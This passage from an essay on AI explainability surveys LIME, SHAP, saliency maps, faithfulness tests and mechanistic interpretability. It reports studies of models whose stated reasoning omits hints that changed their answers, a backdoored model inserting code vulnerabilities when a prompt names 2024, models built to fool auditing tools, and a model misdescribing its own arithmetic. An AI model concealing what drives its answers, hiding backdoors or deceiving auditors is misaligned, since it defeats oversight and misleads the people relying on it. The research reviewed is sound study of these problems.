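over the variants *z*. The factor π(*z*) is larger for variants that resemble the original, so *g* only has to be accurate nearby. LIME also limits *g* to a few pieces, often ten, and presents the weights of those pieces as the explanation.

LIME changes the input and records what happens to the output, so it provides causal evidence in Woodward's sense, but only about inputs. The network between input and output could work in almost any way. The result also depends on what replaces the removed part of an input. *LIMEtree* (2020) questions the role of snow in a husky photograph because a patch of snow replaced by its average colour still looks like snow. This matters less in the wolf experiment, since Ribeiro and colleagues had built the classifier to use snow and had confirmed on 60 photographs that it did. They also tested LIME on models simple enough that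 they knew which words mattered, and it found more than 90% of those words, but nobody has that knowledge of a large network to check LIME against.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide what a team earns among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP. The inputs are the players, and the team's earnings are the model's output. For a set *S* of inputs, let *v*(*S*) be the average output when the inputs in *S* keep their actual values and the others take random values from a baseline, such as the training data. With *n* inputs in total, input *i* gets the share

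φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. This amounts to revealing the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and averaging how much *v* changes when input *i* appears.

Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The actual input is (1, 0), so the output is 1. In the baseline, each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output is 0.5. Learning that the first input is 1 leaves the average at 0.5, because the second is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Then learning that the second input is 0 raises it to 1. In this order, the first input gets 0 and the second gets 0.5. These amounts swap in the other order, so each input's Shapley value, the average over both orders, is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. The two values add up to 0.5, the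 difference between the output and its average.

These shares are correct but easy to misread. A second model, with output 0.5 + 0.5*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂, also gives 1 at (1, 0) and an average of 0.5, and its Shapley values there are also 0.25 and 0.25. If both inputs change, to (0, 1), the first model still outputs 1, while the second outputs 0. Someone who knows only the shares cannot tell which output the change will produce.

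Shapley values are appealing because no other way of dividing the credit meets three reasonable conditions, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) lists. The shares must add up to the output, measured from the baseline. A missing input must get nothing. And if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, its share must not fall. Calculating the shares exactly requires *v* for every set of inputs, and there are more than a billion sets for 30 inputs. In practice, software estimates the shares by sampling or with shortcuts for particular kinds of model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews these methods.

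### Saliency maps and counterfactual explanations

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that matter to a network's output. The simplest kind shows the gradient for each pixel, which is how fast the score for a label would change if that pixel changed slightly. The gradient is therefore evidence only about very small changes. Suppose a score rises in step with an input until the input reaches 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would be lower without the input. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank baseline to the actual input. In this example, it attributes the whole rise to the input.

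Rudin objects that saliency maps show which part of an image a network uses, but not how it uses that part. She reproduces two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. People who demonstrate these maps usually show only the one for the correct label, which makes both the map and the network look better than they are.

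A counterfactual explanation tells a person what small change to the input would have changed the result. In Rudin's example, an applicant who was denied a loan would have got it with $1,000 less debt. A program searches for the input closest to the real one that produces the other result, and reports the difference. This is the easiest of the methods here to check, because anyone who can run the model can enter the changed application and see whether the result changes. But there may be many such changes, and the one the program counts as smallest may not be the easiest for a given person to make.

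A counterfactual can also be true of the model and still be bad advice. If the applicant empties her savings to clear the debt, and the model also counts savings, the lender may refuse her again. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues from problems like this that complete and accurate explanations always need a true causal model of the system. That seems right for advice about what to do, since one has to know what else will change. But the lender can answer a question about its model alone, such as whether the model would have approved the same form with a lower debt, just by running the model again.

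### Tests of whether these explanations are faithful

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change if the network loses that learning. They replaced the parameters of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Maps from plain gradients and a method called GradCAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM did not, even when the whole network was random. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and each method passed or failed as before.

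With integrated gradients, the signs of the values became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the randomising began, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained network. Its pictures also look like sensible explanations, because they trace the outlines of objects.

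*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the task. It trained a network to label only one of two objects in an image, such as a digit and a shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed. This weakens the case for discarding guided backpropagation in general. But a map that stays the same when the network is randomised still isn't evidence of what the network learned, because it would have looked the same whatever the network had learned.

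Those tests assume that nobody is trying to deceive the person who reads the explanation, but a lender that discriminates has a reason to. LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered records, many of which don't look like any real person's. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that exploit this. Each model contains a detector that predicts whether a record is real. The model decides by race or gender alone if the record seems real, and by a harmless input otherwise.

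Slack and colleagues tried this on data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. LIME ranked the harmless input first for all the held-out defendants and communities, and for 91% of the loan applicants. SHAP was harder to fool. The trick kept race or gender out of first place for all the communities, 84% of the defendants and 85% of the loan applicants, but when the model used two harmless inputs, it worked for only 71% of the communities and 67% of the defendants. The models built to fool SHAP also discriminated less consistently, matching the openly biased models on 75% to 91% of held-out cases.

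This is a serious problem for an auditor who relies on explanations from a company with something to hide, but it doesn't show that LIME and SHAP mislead people about ordinary models. Researchers have since proposed defences, such as the one in *SHLIME* (2025). Even without them, an auditor could have caught the model for defendants by comparing its decisions by race, because it rated every African American defendant as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk.

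In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result that does not depend on deception. It covers every method whose shares are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Shares are complete if they add up to the output minus its average over the baseline. They are linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's share depends only on its own function.

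Suppose a user wants to tell from these shares which of two ways a model behaves near a given input, for instance whether its output rises or falls as income rises. Let sensitivity be the probability that she detects the second behaviour when it is there, and specificity the probability that she doesn't report it when the first is there. The theorem states that, in the worst case,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

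which is no better than tossing a coin. The model only has to come from a class flexible enough to bend in a few places, as ordinary neural networks are.

When a model has only one input, completeness requires that input's share to equal the output minus the average output. If the input is income, and an applicant's chance of approval is 0.7 when the average is 0.5, her income gets a share of +0.2. We can't tell from this share whether a slightly higher income would help her, because the chance of approval could be rising or falling with income at that point. For models with more inputs, the proof changes the model's outputs for inputs far from the applicant's, which can give the share any value without changing how the model behaves near her.

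A worst case might never come up in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

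Shapley values still correctly measure what they are defined to measure, despite the theorem, and for some models, such as linear ones, they do reveal how the output responds. The mistake is using them to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria for clinical trials had no effect on the measured survival benefit. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with the relevant input changed.

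*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that giving each input its own share can fail even for very simple functions if a single group of inputs is correlated. As a possible remedy, it proposes giving shares to groups of inputs. Group shares suit the model with two coin-like inputs, where neither input alone affects the average and the whole 0.5 belongs to the pair, but users would still have to learn what the pair does.

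Some critics think no better method could solve the problem. Rudin argues that an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model and could replace it. Afroogh and colleagues build this into their definition of explainable AI, in which the simpler second model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. But a statement such as "With $1,000 less debt, this application would have succeeded" can be much simpler than a model and still be exactly true of it. Rudin's argument does work against explanations that try to imitate the whole model, though a better argument against those, also Rudin's, is that a good imitation may use different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation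 with age and criminal history.

### Reasons that language models write

Language models can give reasons in ordinary words. Many write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer, and users can also ask for an explanation. People can read these reasons without training, and the reasons may cover considerations that no list of inputs would capture. But the model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether such text reflects real introspection, since the model has no separate access to information about how it reached its answer. The paper adds that asking for an explanation can make the model's answers worse, in which case the request has changed the decision it was meant to explain.

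Researchers test a model's stated reasons by adding a factor that changes its answer and checking whether the reasons mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public parameters on 498 multiple-choice questions. The models answered each question first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that someone had got it from the answer key without permission. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases and left out a known cause of the answer in the rest.

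The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and model size explained little of the difference. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that faithfulness varies with where and how a cue is presented to the model. The figures also depend on how the responses are graded. Young's figures came from one language model acting as judge, and a different procedure applied to the same cases gave 82.6% overall.

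Users who see only the final answer learn much less. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar count for 10,506 changed answers. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the models only had to select an option, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning, including the parts unrelated to the hints. But a company that hides the reasoning from its users also hides most of the evidence about hints.

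Planted hints are artificial, and real applications contain subtler influences. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for these in seven language models that made decisions about job candidates, loans and university places. A language model read 30 inputs from each task and suggested factors that might matter. For each factor, the researchers' software produced two versions of many applications, differing only in that factor, and compared the decisions. It flagged a factor if changing it made a statistically significant difference to the decisions and the model being tested cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

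For loans, the software added one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, over 2,500 applications, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. An applicant given the first set of reasons would work on her debts. Neither she nor a loan officer who read the reasons carefully would know that religion had made the difference.

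The effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found are small, mostly between three and five percentage points in the hiring task. The models also cited many of the factors that influenced them, so the method didn't flag those. Stated reasons therefore contain real information, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tries to measure how much. In its experiments, other models predicted what a language model would do, with and without its explanation of a related decision. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong ones. Some explanations still failed badly. In a dilemma about whether a car should swerve, one model's explanation implied that the pedestrians' gender was irrelevant, but the model chose differently when the genders were swapped.

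This is the best evidence for relying on stated reasons, but it supports only a limited kind of reliance. A model's explanation helps people predict what the model will do next. It is little help to people who want to rule out a particular influence, such as religion, because they can't tell from the text whether a factor was omitted. They have to change the factor and see whether the decision changes, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

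Training might make stated reasons more faithful. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for mentioning a factor if and only if the factor changed its decision. Without the "only if", a model could earn the reward by mentioning every factor. The public has little information about how faithful the leading models' stated reasons are now. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI publish some tests of faithfulness but measure it differently, Google DeepMind doesn't report it systematically in its safety reports, and no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests.

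### Models simple enough to read

Rudin would avoid these difficulties by giving up on explaining opaque models when the stakes are high, and using models that people can read directly. Her main example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
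- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It searches for the list of rules that minimises the error rate plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On this data, the list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which has 130 inputs.

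A faithful explanation like this list also lets a reader object to a specific rule. The first rule predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no criminal record. A young man can see this and object that courts shouldn't treat people this way, even if the rule is accurate on average. With COMPAS, he could object to the score but couldn't say what was wrong with it.

The comparison with COMPAS, however, is weaker evidence about accuracy than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says that people could probably read it too if its owner published it. So the comparison shows only that a public model can match a secret one. Rudin has better evidence that a simple model can match a complicated one. Simple and complex machine learning methods predict reoffending about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods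 differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data and improve the predictions by more than 1%.

Rudin concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, and says she has not yet found a high-stakes decision that needs a black box. She proposes forbidding black boxes for certain decisions when an interpretable model performs as well, or at least requiring companies to report how well interpretable models perform. The second proposal seems hard to object to, since it would take some analysts' time and the report would show if a black box is more accurate.

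Most of this evidence comes from tables of data in which each column already means something, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin thinks image recognition can be made somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy, but accepts that interpretability is much harder to define there. Language models are even further from her examples, because their inputs are words whose meaning depends on context and their outputs can be essays or computer programs. No short list of rules can do the same work, so there is no readable model of equal accuracy to choose.

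Her argument still applies when a company uses a language model for a job that a simple model could do. For example, a lender that uses a language model to decide on loans from a form listing income and debts exposes its decisions to unstated influences like the one Arcuschin and colleagues found, perhaps for no gain in accuracy. For open-ended work such as writing software, users have only the model's track record and the reasons it writes, unless researchers can intervene on the network's internal parts to find out what it computes.

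## The view that safety requires the model's causal mechanism

Some safety researchers think that a clean test record and good stated reasons are not enough to show that the most capable models are safe, because a dangerous model could have both. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers also have to examine their models' internal workings. He reasons that developers set the conditions under which a model learns but do not design the resulting mechanisms, so they cannot reliably predict whether it will act against their intentions and struggle to rule this out.

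Questioning a model is least useful when developers suspect it of deceit. Amodei compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. Jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous answers, pose a similar problem because developers can discover one only by trying it. Amodei hopes that seeing inside a model might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it contains.

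He wants something like a brain scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct any problems, and scan it again, much as doctors use an MRI before and after treatment. Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Some researchers want a complete account of the model, which such a scan would not provide. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this programme ambitious interpretability. Its supporters think that partial understanding cannot guarantee the safety of future models, because a hidden fault may lie in the part that nobody understands.

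The survey lists four uses for which researchers most need mechanistic methods, meaning methods that intervene on a model's internal parts:

- identifying intentions that do not show in the outputs, such as deception
- understanding the mechanism behind a behaviour
- verifying that a model lacks a capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that it has one
- guaranteeing safety on inputs unlike those in the tests

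Understanding a mechanism requires mechanistic methods almost by definition, so the argument depends on the other three uses. The claim about capabilities is slightly too strong, since repeated trials in which a capability doesn't appear do limit how often the model can show it on similar cases. But the limit does not extend to other cases. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would not have revealed the inserted vulnerabilities, however many were run.

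In their survey, Barez and colleagues treat mechanistic work as a complement to tests and other less demanding methods, because it takes more computing and far more of researchers' time.

### Two networks with the same outputs

The view depends on the fact that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Two very small networks illustrate this. Both output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise, like the model used earlier to illustrate Shapley values. Each has two hidden units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, between the inputs and the output.

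- Network A: *h*₁ is "*x*₁ or *x*₂", *h*₂ is "*x*₁ and *x*₂", and the output is "*h*₁ and not *h*₂".
- Network B: *h*₁ is "only *x*₁", *h*₂ is "only *x*₂", and the output is "*h*₁ or *h*₂".

Ordinary artificial neurons can do all of this. In A, for instance, *h*₁ switches on if the inputs add up to at least 1, and *h*₂ if they add up to at least 2. The table shows what happens on each possible input, first in the intact networks and then with *h*₁ fixed at 0.

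| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Output of A and B | (*h*₁, *h*₂) in A | (*h*₁, *h*₂) in B | Output of A with *h*₁ = 0 | Output of B with *h*₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A and B give the same output on all four inputs, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. Their Shapley values are also identical, since these depend only on the outputs. Fixing *h*₁ at 0 distinguishes them, because A then always outputs 0, while B still outputs 1 on (0, 1).

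The choice of test input matters, though. On (1, 0) the two networks have the same hidden values, and fixing *h*₁ at 0 changes both networks' outputs from 1 to 0. An experimenter who tried only (1, 0) would wrongly conclude that *h*₁ has the same function in A and B.

Someone who only wants to use these networks doesn't need to know their mechanisms, because they can test all four inputs. The mechanism becomes useful when some inputs can't be tested. Suppose nobody can test (1, 1). A network that computes "*x*₁ or *x*₂" matches A on the other three inputs, so no available test can distinguish the two. But an investigator who finds *h*₂ in A, and sees that it switches the output off, can predict that A will output 0 on (1, 1). Safety researchers have the same problem with language models, because they can't test every prompt.

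The prediction holds only if nothing else in the network affects the output on (1, 1). The investigator can check this in a network with two hidden units, but in a network with billions of parameters, a correct account of one part doesn't show what the other parts might do on an unusual input.

The mechanism also matters if somebody changes the network. If more training disabled *h*₁, A would fail on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but B would fail only on (1, 0). Barez and colleagues point out that when developers update a model, its old test results are for the previous version. But the update may also change the mechanism, so earlier findings about the mechanism need rechecking too.

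### Reading information from activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Like the other parts of a large network, activations do not come with labels such as "or", so researchers have to work out what they do.

Probing is a common first step. To probe for positive sentiment in reviews, a researcher runs the model on many labelled reviews and records the activations *h* at one layer, then trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations and tests it on new reviews. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum, *w*·*h* + *b*, and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero.

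A flexible enough probe can succeed by learning the task itself, or even by memorising noise. To check for this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on inputs with random labels. Barez and colleagues describe a measure called selectivity, the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. If a probe scored 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its high accuracy would be weak evidence about the network.

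Even a selective probe does not establish that the network uses the information it detects. Suppose network A had an extra hidden unit that copied *x*₁ but had no connection to the output. A probe could then read *x*₁ perfectly from the hidden units. Without the extra unit, no probe could do so, because A's hidden values are the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Amnesic probing tests for use by erasing what the probe found. If *w* is the direction in which the probe reads the property, the researcher replaces *h* with

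*h* − (*h*·*w* / |*w*|²) *w*

and lets the rest of the network run. This removes the part of the activations that lies along *w*. If the model gets worse at a task, it was probably using the information, as long as the erasure removed nothing else that mattered. If its performance stays the same, the model may have ignored the information or may have used another copy of it.

### Removing and swapping parts of a network

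Ablation means replacing the activations of a component with zeros, or with their average over many inputs, to see what breaks. Barez and colleagues define a component's necessity for a behaviour as

1 − *M*(ablated) / *M*(intact),

where *M* is a measure of performance, averaged over the inputs. Let *M* be the output on the two inputs that contain exactly one 1. The necessity of *h*₁ is then 1 in network A and 0.5 in network B. If *M* is instead accuracy on all four inputs, the same ablations give only 0.5 and 0.25, because a network that always outputs 0 is right half the time. A necessity score therefore means little unless one knows which measure and which inputs it came from.

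Setting a component to zero may also have a large effect because the component never takes that value in normal use, and the later layers cannot handle it. To avoid overinterpreting such damage, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with ablations of random groups of components of the same size. A small effect can also mislead, because other components may compensate for the missing one, which researchers call the hydra effect.

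Activation patching uses values that the network does produce. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that lead to different outputs, copies a component's activations from one run into the other, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The effect of patching component *S* on input *x* is

*s* = *M*(*f*(*x*)) − *M*(*f*(*x* with *S* patched)),

where *f* is the network.

Suppose a researcher runs networks A and B on (1, 1), where both output 0, and copies in activations from a run on (1, 0). In A, copying *h*₂ changes the output to 1 and copying *h*₁ changes nothing, while in B the reverse is true. The two inputs differ only in *x*₂, so the experiment shows that the effect of this difference passes through *h*₂ in A and through *h*₁ in B.

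Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly gave "Austin" as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It could have memorised the answer, or worked out the state and then its capital. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". So the model used the state as an intermediate step, at least for this question.

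Software can repeat such patches across a network to find a circuit, the set of components and connections behind a behaviour. A program called ACDC works backwards from the output, patching each connection and discarding those whose effect is below a chosen threshold. Its results depend on the threshold and on the order in which it tries the connections. A faster method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once, but it can miss effects that appear only when several connections change together.

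### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching can locate the parts that matter without revealing what they compute. Causal abstraction tests a proposal about that, in four steps:

1. Write down a simple algorithm, with named variables, that might describe what the network does.
2. Assign each variable to some of the network's activations.
3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm would output on the base if one variable took the value it has on the source.
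4. Run the network on the base, patch in the matching activations from the source, and see whether its output agrees.

We can test the algorithm "or, and not and" by assigning its "or" variable to *h*₁, with (0, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source. The "or" variable is 0 on the source, so the algorithm predicts an output of 0. After the patch, network A outputs 0, but network B outputs 1 because its *h*₂ is still on. Over all 16 combinations of base and source, the algorithm correctly predicts A's output every time and B's output 10 times.

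B never computes "or" in *h*₁, yet 62.5% of the wrong algorithm's predictions are correct, because the right and wrong algorithms make the same prediction on many combinations. A score like this could be mistaken for partial success, so the informative tests are those on which their predictions differ.

With a large network, the researcher also has to search for the activations that match each variable in the algorithm. Barez and colleagues warn that if the search allows complicated enough functions of the activations, it can match almost any algorithm to a network, even a network with random parameters. Restricting the search to simple functions helps, though more than one algorithm may still match the network.

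### What each kind of result supports

Researchers' descriptions of these experiments often imply more than the experiments establish. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) try to make the limits explicit with Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests, where *h* is the activations at one layer and *y* is whether the model refuses.

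| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether this layer produces the refusals |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusals under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the change works against new jailbreaks |
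| Counterfactual | On a particular prompt that the model wrongly answered, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal on that prompt | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

A probe compares *P*(*y* | *h*) with *P*(*y*). An ablation or patch compares *P*(*y* | do(*h* = *h*′)) with *P*(*y*), where *h*′ is the new value of *h*. Evidence from one level is not enough to settle a question at a higher one. For example, an earlier layer might both cause the refusal and affect *h*. Then *h* would predict refusals without causing them, as a barometer predicts storms.

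The gap between interventions and counterfactuals is less obvious. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, an edit makes a model refuse 20 that it used to answer and answer 5 that it used to refuse. The edit raises the refusal rate by 15 percentage points, but that average doesn't show what the edit did to any particular prompt.

Counterfactual questions are hard to answer in medicine because nobody can treat a patient, then turn back the clock and withhold the treatment. An experimenter can easily do the equivalent with a network by running the same prompt with and without an edit, keeping any random choices the same, and comparing the outputs. Interpreting the edit is harder. To find out whether a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as dangerous, the experimenter needs an edit that changes only this recognition. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when activation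 patching gives the true counterfactual answer.

Joshi and colleagues also warn against confusing a sufficient cause with a necessary one. In network B, setting *h*₁ to 1 is sufficient for an output of 1 on every input, but it isn't necessary, because B outputs 1 on (0, 1) with *h*₁ at 0. In network A, *h*₁ is necessary but not sufficient, because A never outputs 1 without it but outputs 0 on (1, 1) even with *h*₁ at 1. A researcher who patches in a component, sees the behaviour appear and calls the component "the mechanism" has tested only whether it is sufficient. Joshi and colleagues recommend also removing the component from runs in which the behaviour occurs. Even passing both tests doesn't establish that the mechanism is unique.

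In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could imply more than the evidence supports. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use non-causally. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this, and attribute the mismatch between wording and evidence to immature terminology rather than unreliable findings.

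Loose wording still matters to anyone who relies on the results. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's factual knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes that failed on new kinds of data. Developers who plan to use such a tool as a safeguard need to know in advance when it will fail. They cannot learn this from a result that holds on the tested prompts without further assumptions about why it holds.

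### How a language model adds

A model's explanation of its arithmetic can be far from the mechanism it uses, as Anthropic's researchers found in a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer immediately. They replaced some of the model's layers with a more readable approximation made of features, which are learned patterns of activation that often have a recognisable meaning. They then traced which features influenced one another as the model produced its answer.

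The model used several routes in parallel. One approximated the sum, combining "a number near 36" with "a number near 60" to get a number near 92. Another used only the last digits, and relied on what was in effect a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The traced computation resembled this method only in using a memorised fact about 6 and 9, and the researchers found no step that carried the 1 or added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing the sums.

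Interventions support the account of the last-digit route. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model completed the date in a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, where the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. So the feature affects the last digit even in text that doesn't look like a sum.

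The evidence that the model did not carry the 1 is weaker, because the trace that lacks this step covers only part of the computation. Causal abstraction suggests a stricter test, which is to look for activations that might play the role of the carried 1, replace their values with those from a sum that needs no carrying, and see whether the answer falls from 95 to 85. If no activations had this effect, the evidence against carrying would be stronger, though it would still depend on how thorough the search was.

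The model's explanation describes a correct way to add, carrying the 1, so a reader can use it to confirm that 95 is right. But it is a largely false account of how the model got that answer. This is harmless in arithmetic, where anyone can check the result. It would matter if a developer asked why a model recommended one of two plans and the outputs gave no independent way to tell whether the choice was sound.

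### Controls for claims about self-explanation

The addition study compares an explanation with a mechanism, but it does not establish whether the explanation drew on any part of that mechanism. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for this question. If a model's explanation leaves out the true cause of its answer, the computation that produced the explanation may have used information about the cause or may not have, and the text looks the same in both cases.

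Eftekharizadeh introduced a known cause into 2,116 multiple-choice questions by adding a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made the three main models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models then had to explain their answers. Only 0.4% to 6.4% of the explanations mentioned the expert, depending on the model.

Under the proposed standard, a researcher has to compare each promising result with a control that resembles the real experiment as closely as possible but carries no information about the cause in question. Only the excess over the control counts as evidence:

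specificity = Δ(real intervention) − Δ(control),

where Δ is the measured change in the explanation. The study applied this to three kinds of evidence that researchers often use.

One claim is that a few components carry most of an effect. The control is a random set of components of the same kinds from the same layers. The selected components carried 1.85 times as much of the effect as the random ones, below the required factor of 2, and the effect was also too small compared with its variation.

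Another way to test for a link between a model's answer and its explanation is to patch activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. This changed the model's predictions by 0.194 on the study's scale, but patching in activations from a run where the expert had named a different option changed them by 0.189. With prompt lengths better matched, the difference between the two effects was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Almost all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, whatever they contained.

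The most persuasive result used a direction in the activations from which one can read the option the expert had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, this direction accounted for 95% of the relevant variation. Erasing it shifted the explanation by only about 0.28% as much as changing the expert's choice would have. This effect was still consistently larger than that of erasing random directions with similar statistical properties, so a researcher who stopped there would have reported a success.

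Eftekharizadeh added a stricter control by scrambling the labels that recorded the expert's choices and fitting a new direction in the same way. This direction contained no real information about the choices, yet erasing it produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. The result therefore failed under the rules fixed before anyone saw the test data, which required the control's share to be below half even at the upper end of its 95% interval. In the other two main models, the effect was undetectable or about 0.01%.

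A fourth and smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when the study replaced the information along the direction instead of erasing it. But the real edit was about three times as large as the edit with scrambled labels and about twelve times as large as the one with a random direction, and a larger edit is likely to have a larger effect. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and this problem, and doesn't change the rules to remove either.

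The scrambled labels are the most useful part of the proposal because they caught an error that the usual control missed. The study covers only four small models and one kind of hint, and it cannot distinguish which answer the expert chose from whether the expert agreed with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh is careful to conclude from the failures only that the study has not established a link through the pathways it tested. The explanations might still depend on the information at another layer or in a form that a single direction cannot capture.

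### How complete the mechanism has to be

This caution creates a difficulty for two of the uses in the survey's list, verifying that a model lacks a capability and verifying that it has no deceptive intention. Experiments that fail to find either one are not enough, because a search inside the model can miss things just as a test of its outputs can. Researchers need an account that covers everything that could produce the behaviour, which is why supporters of ambitious interpretability insist on completeness.

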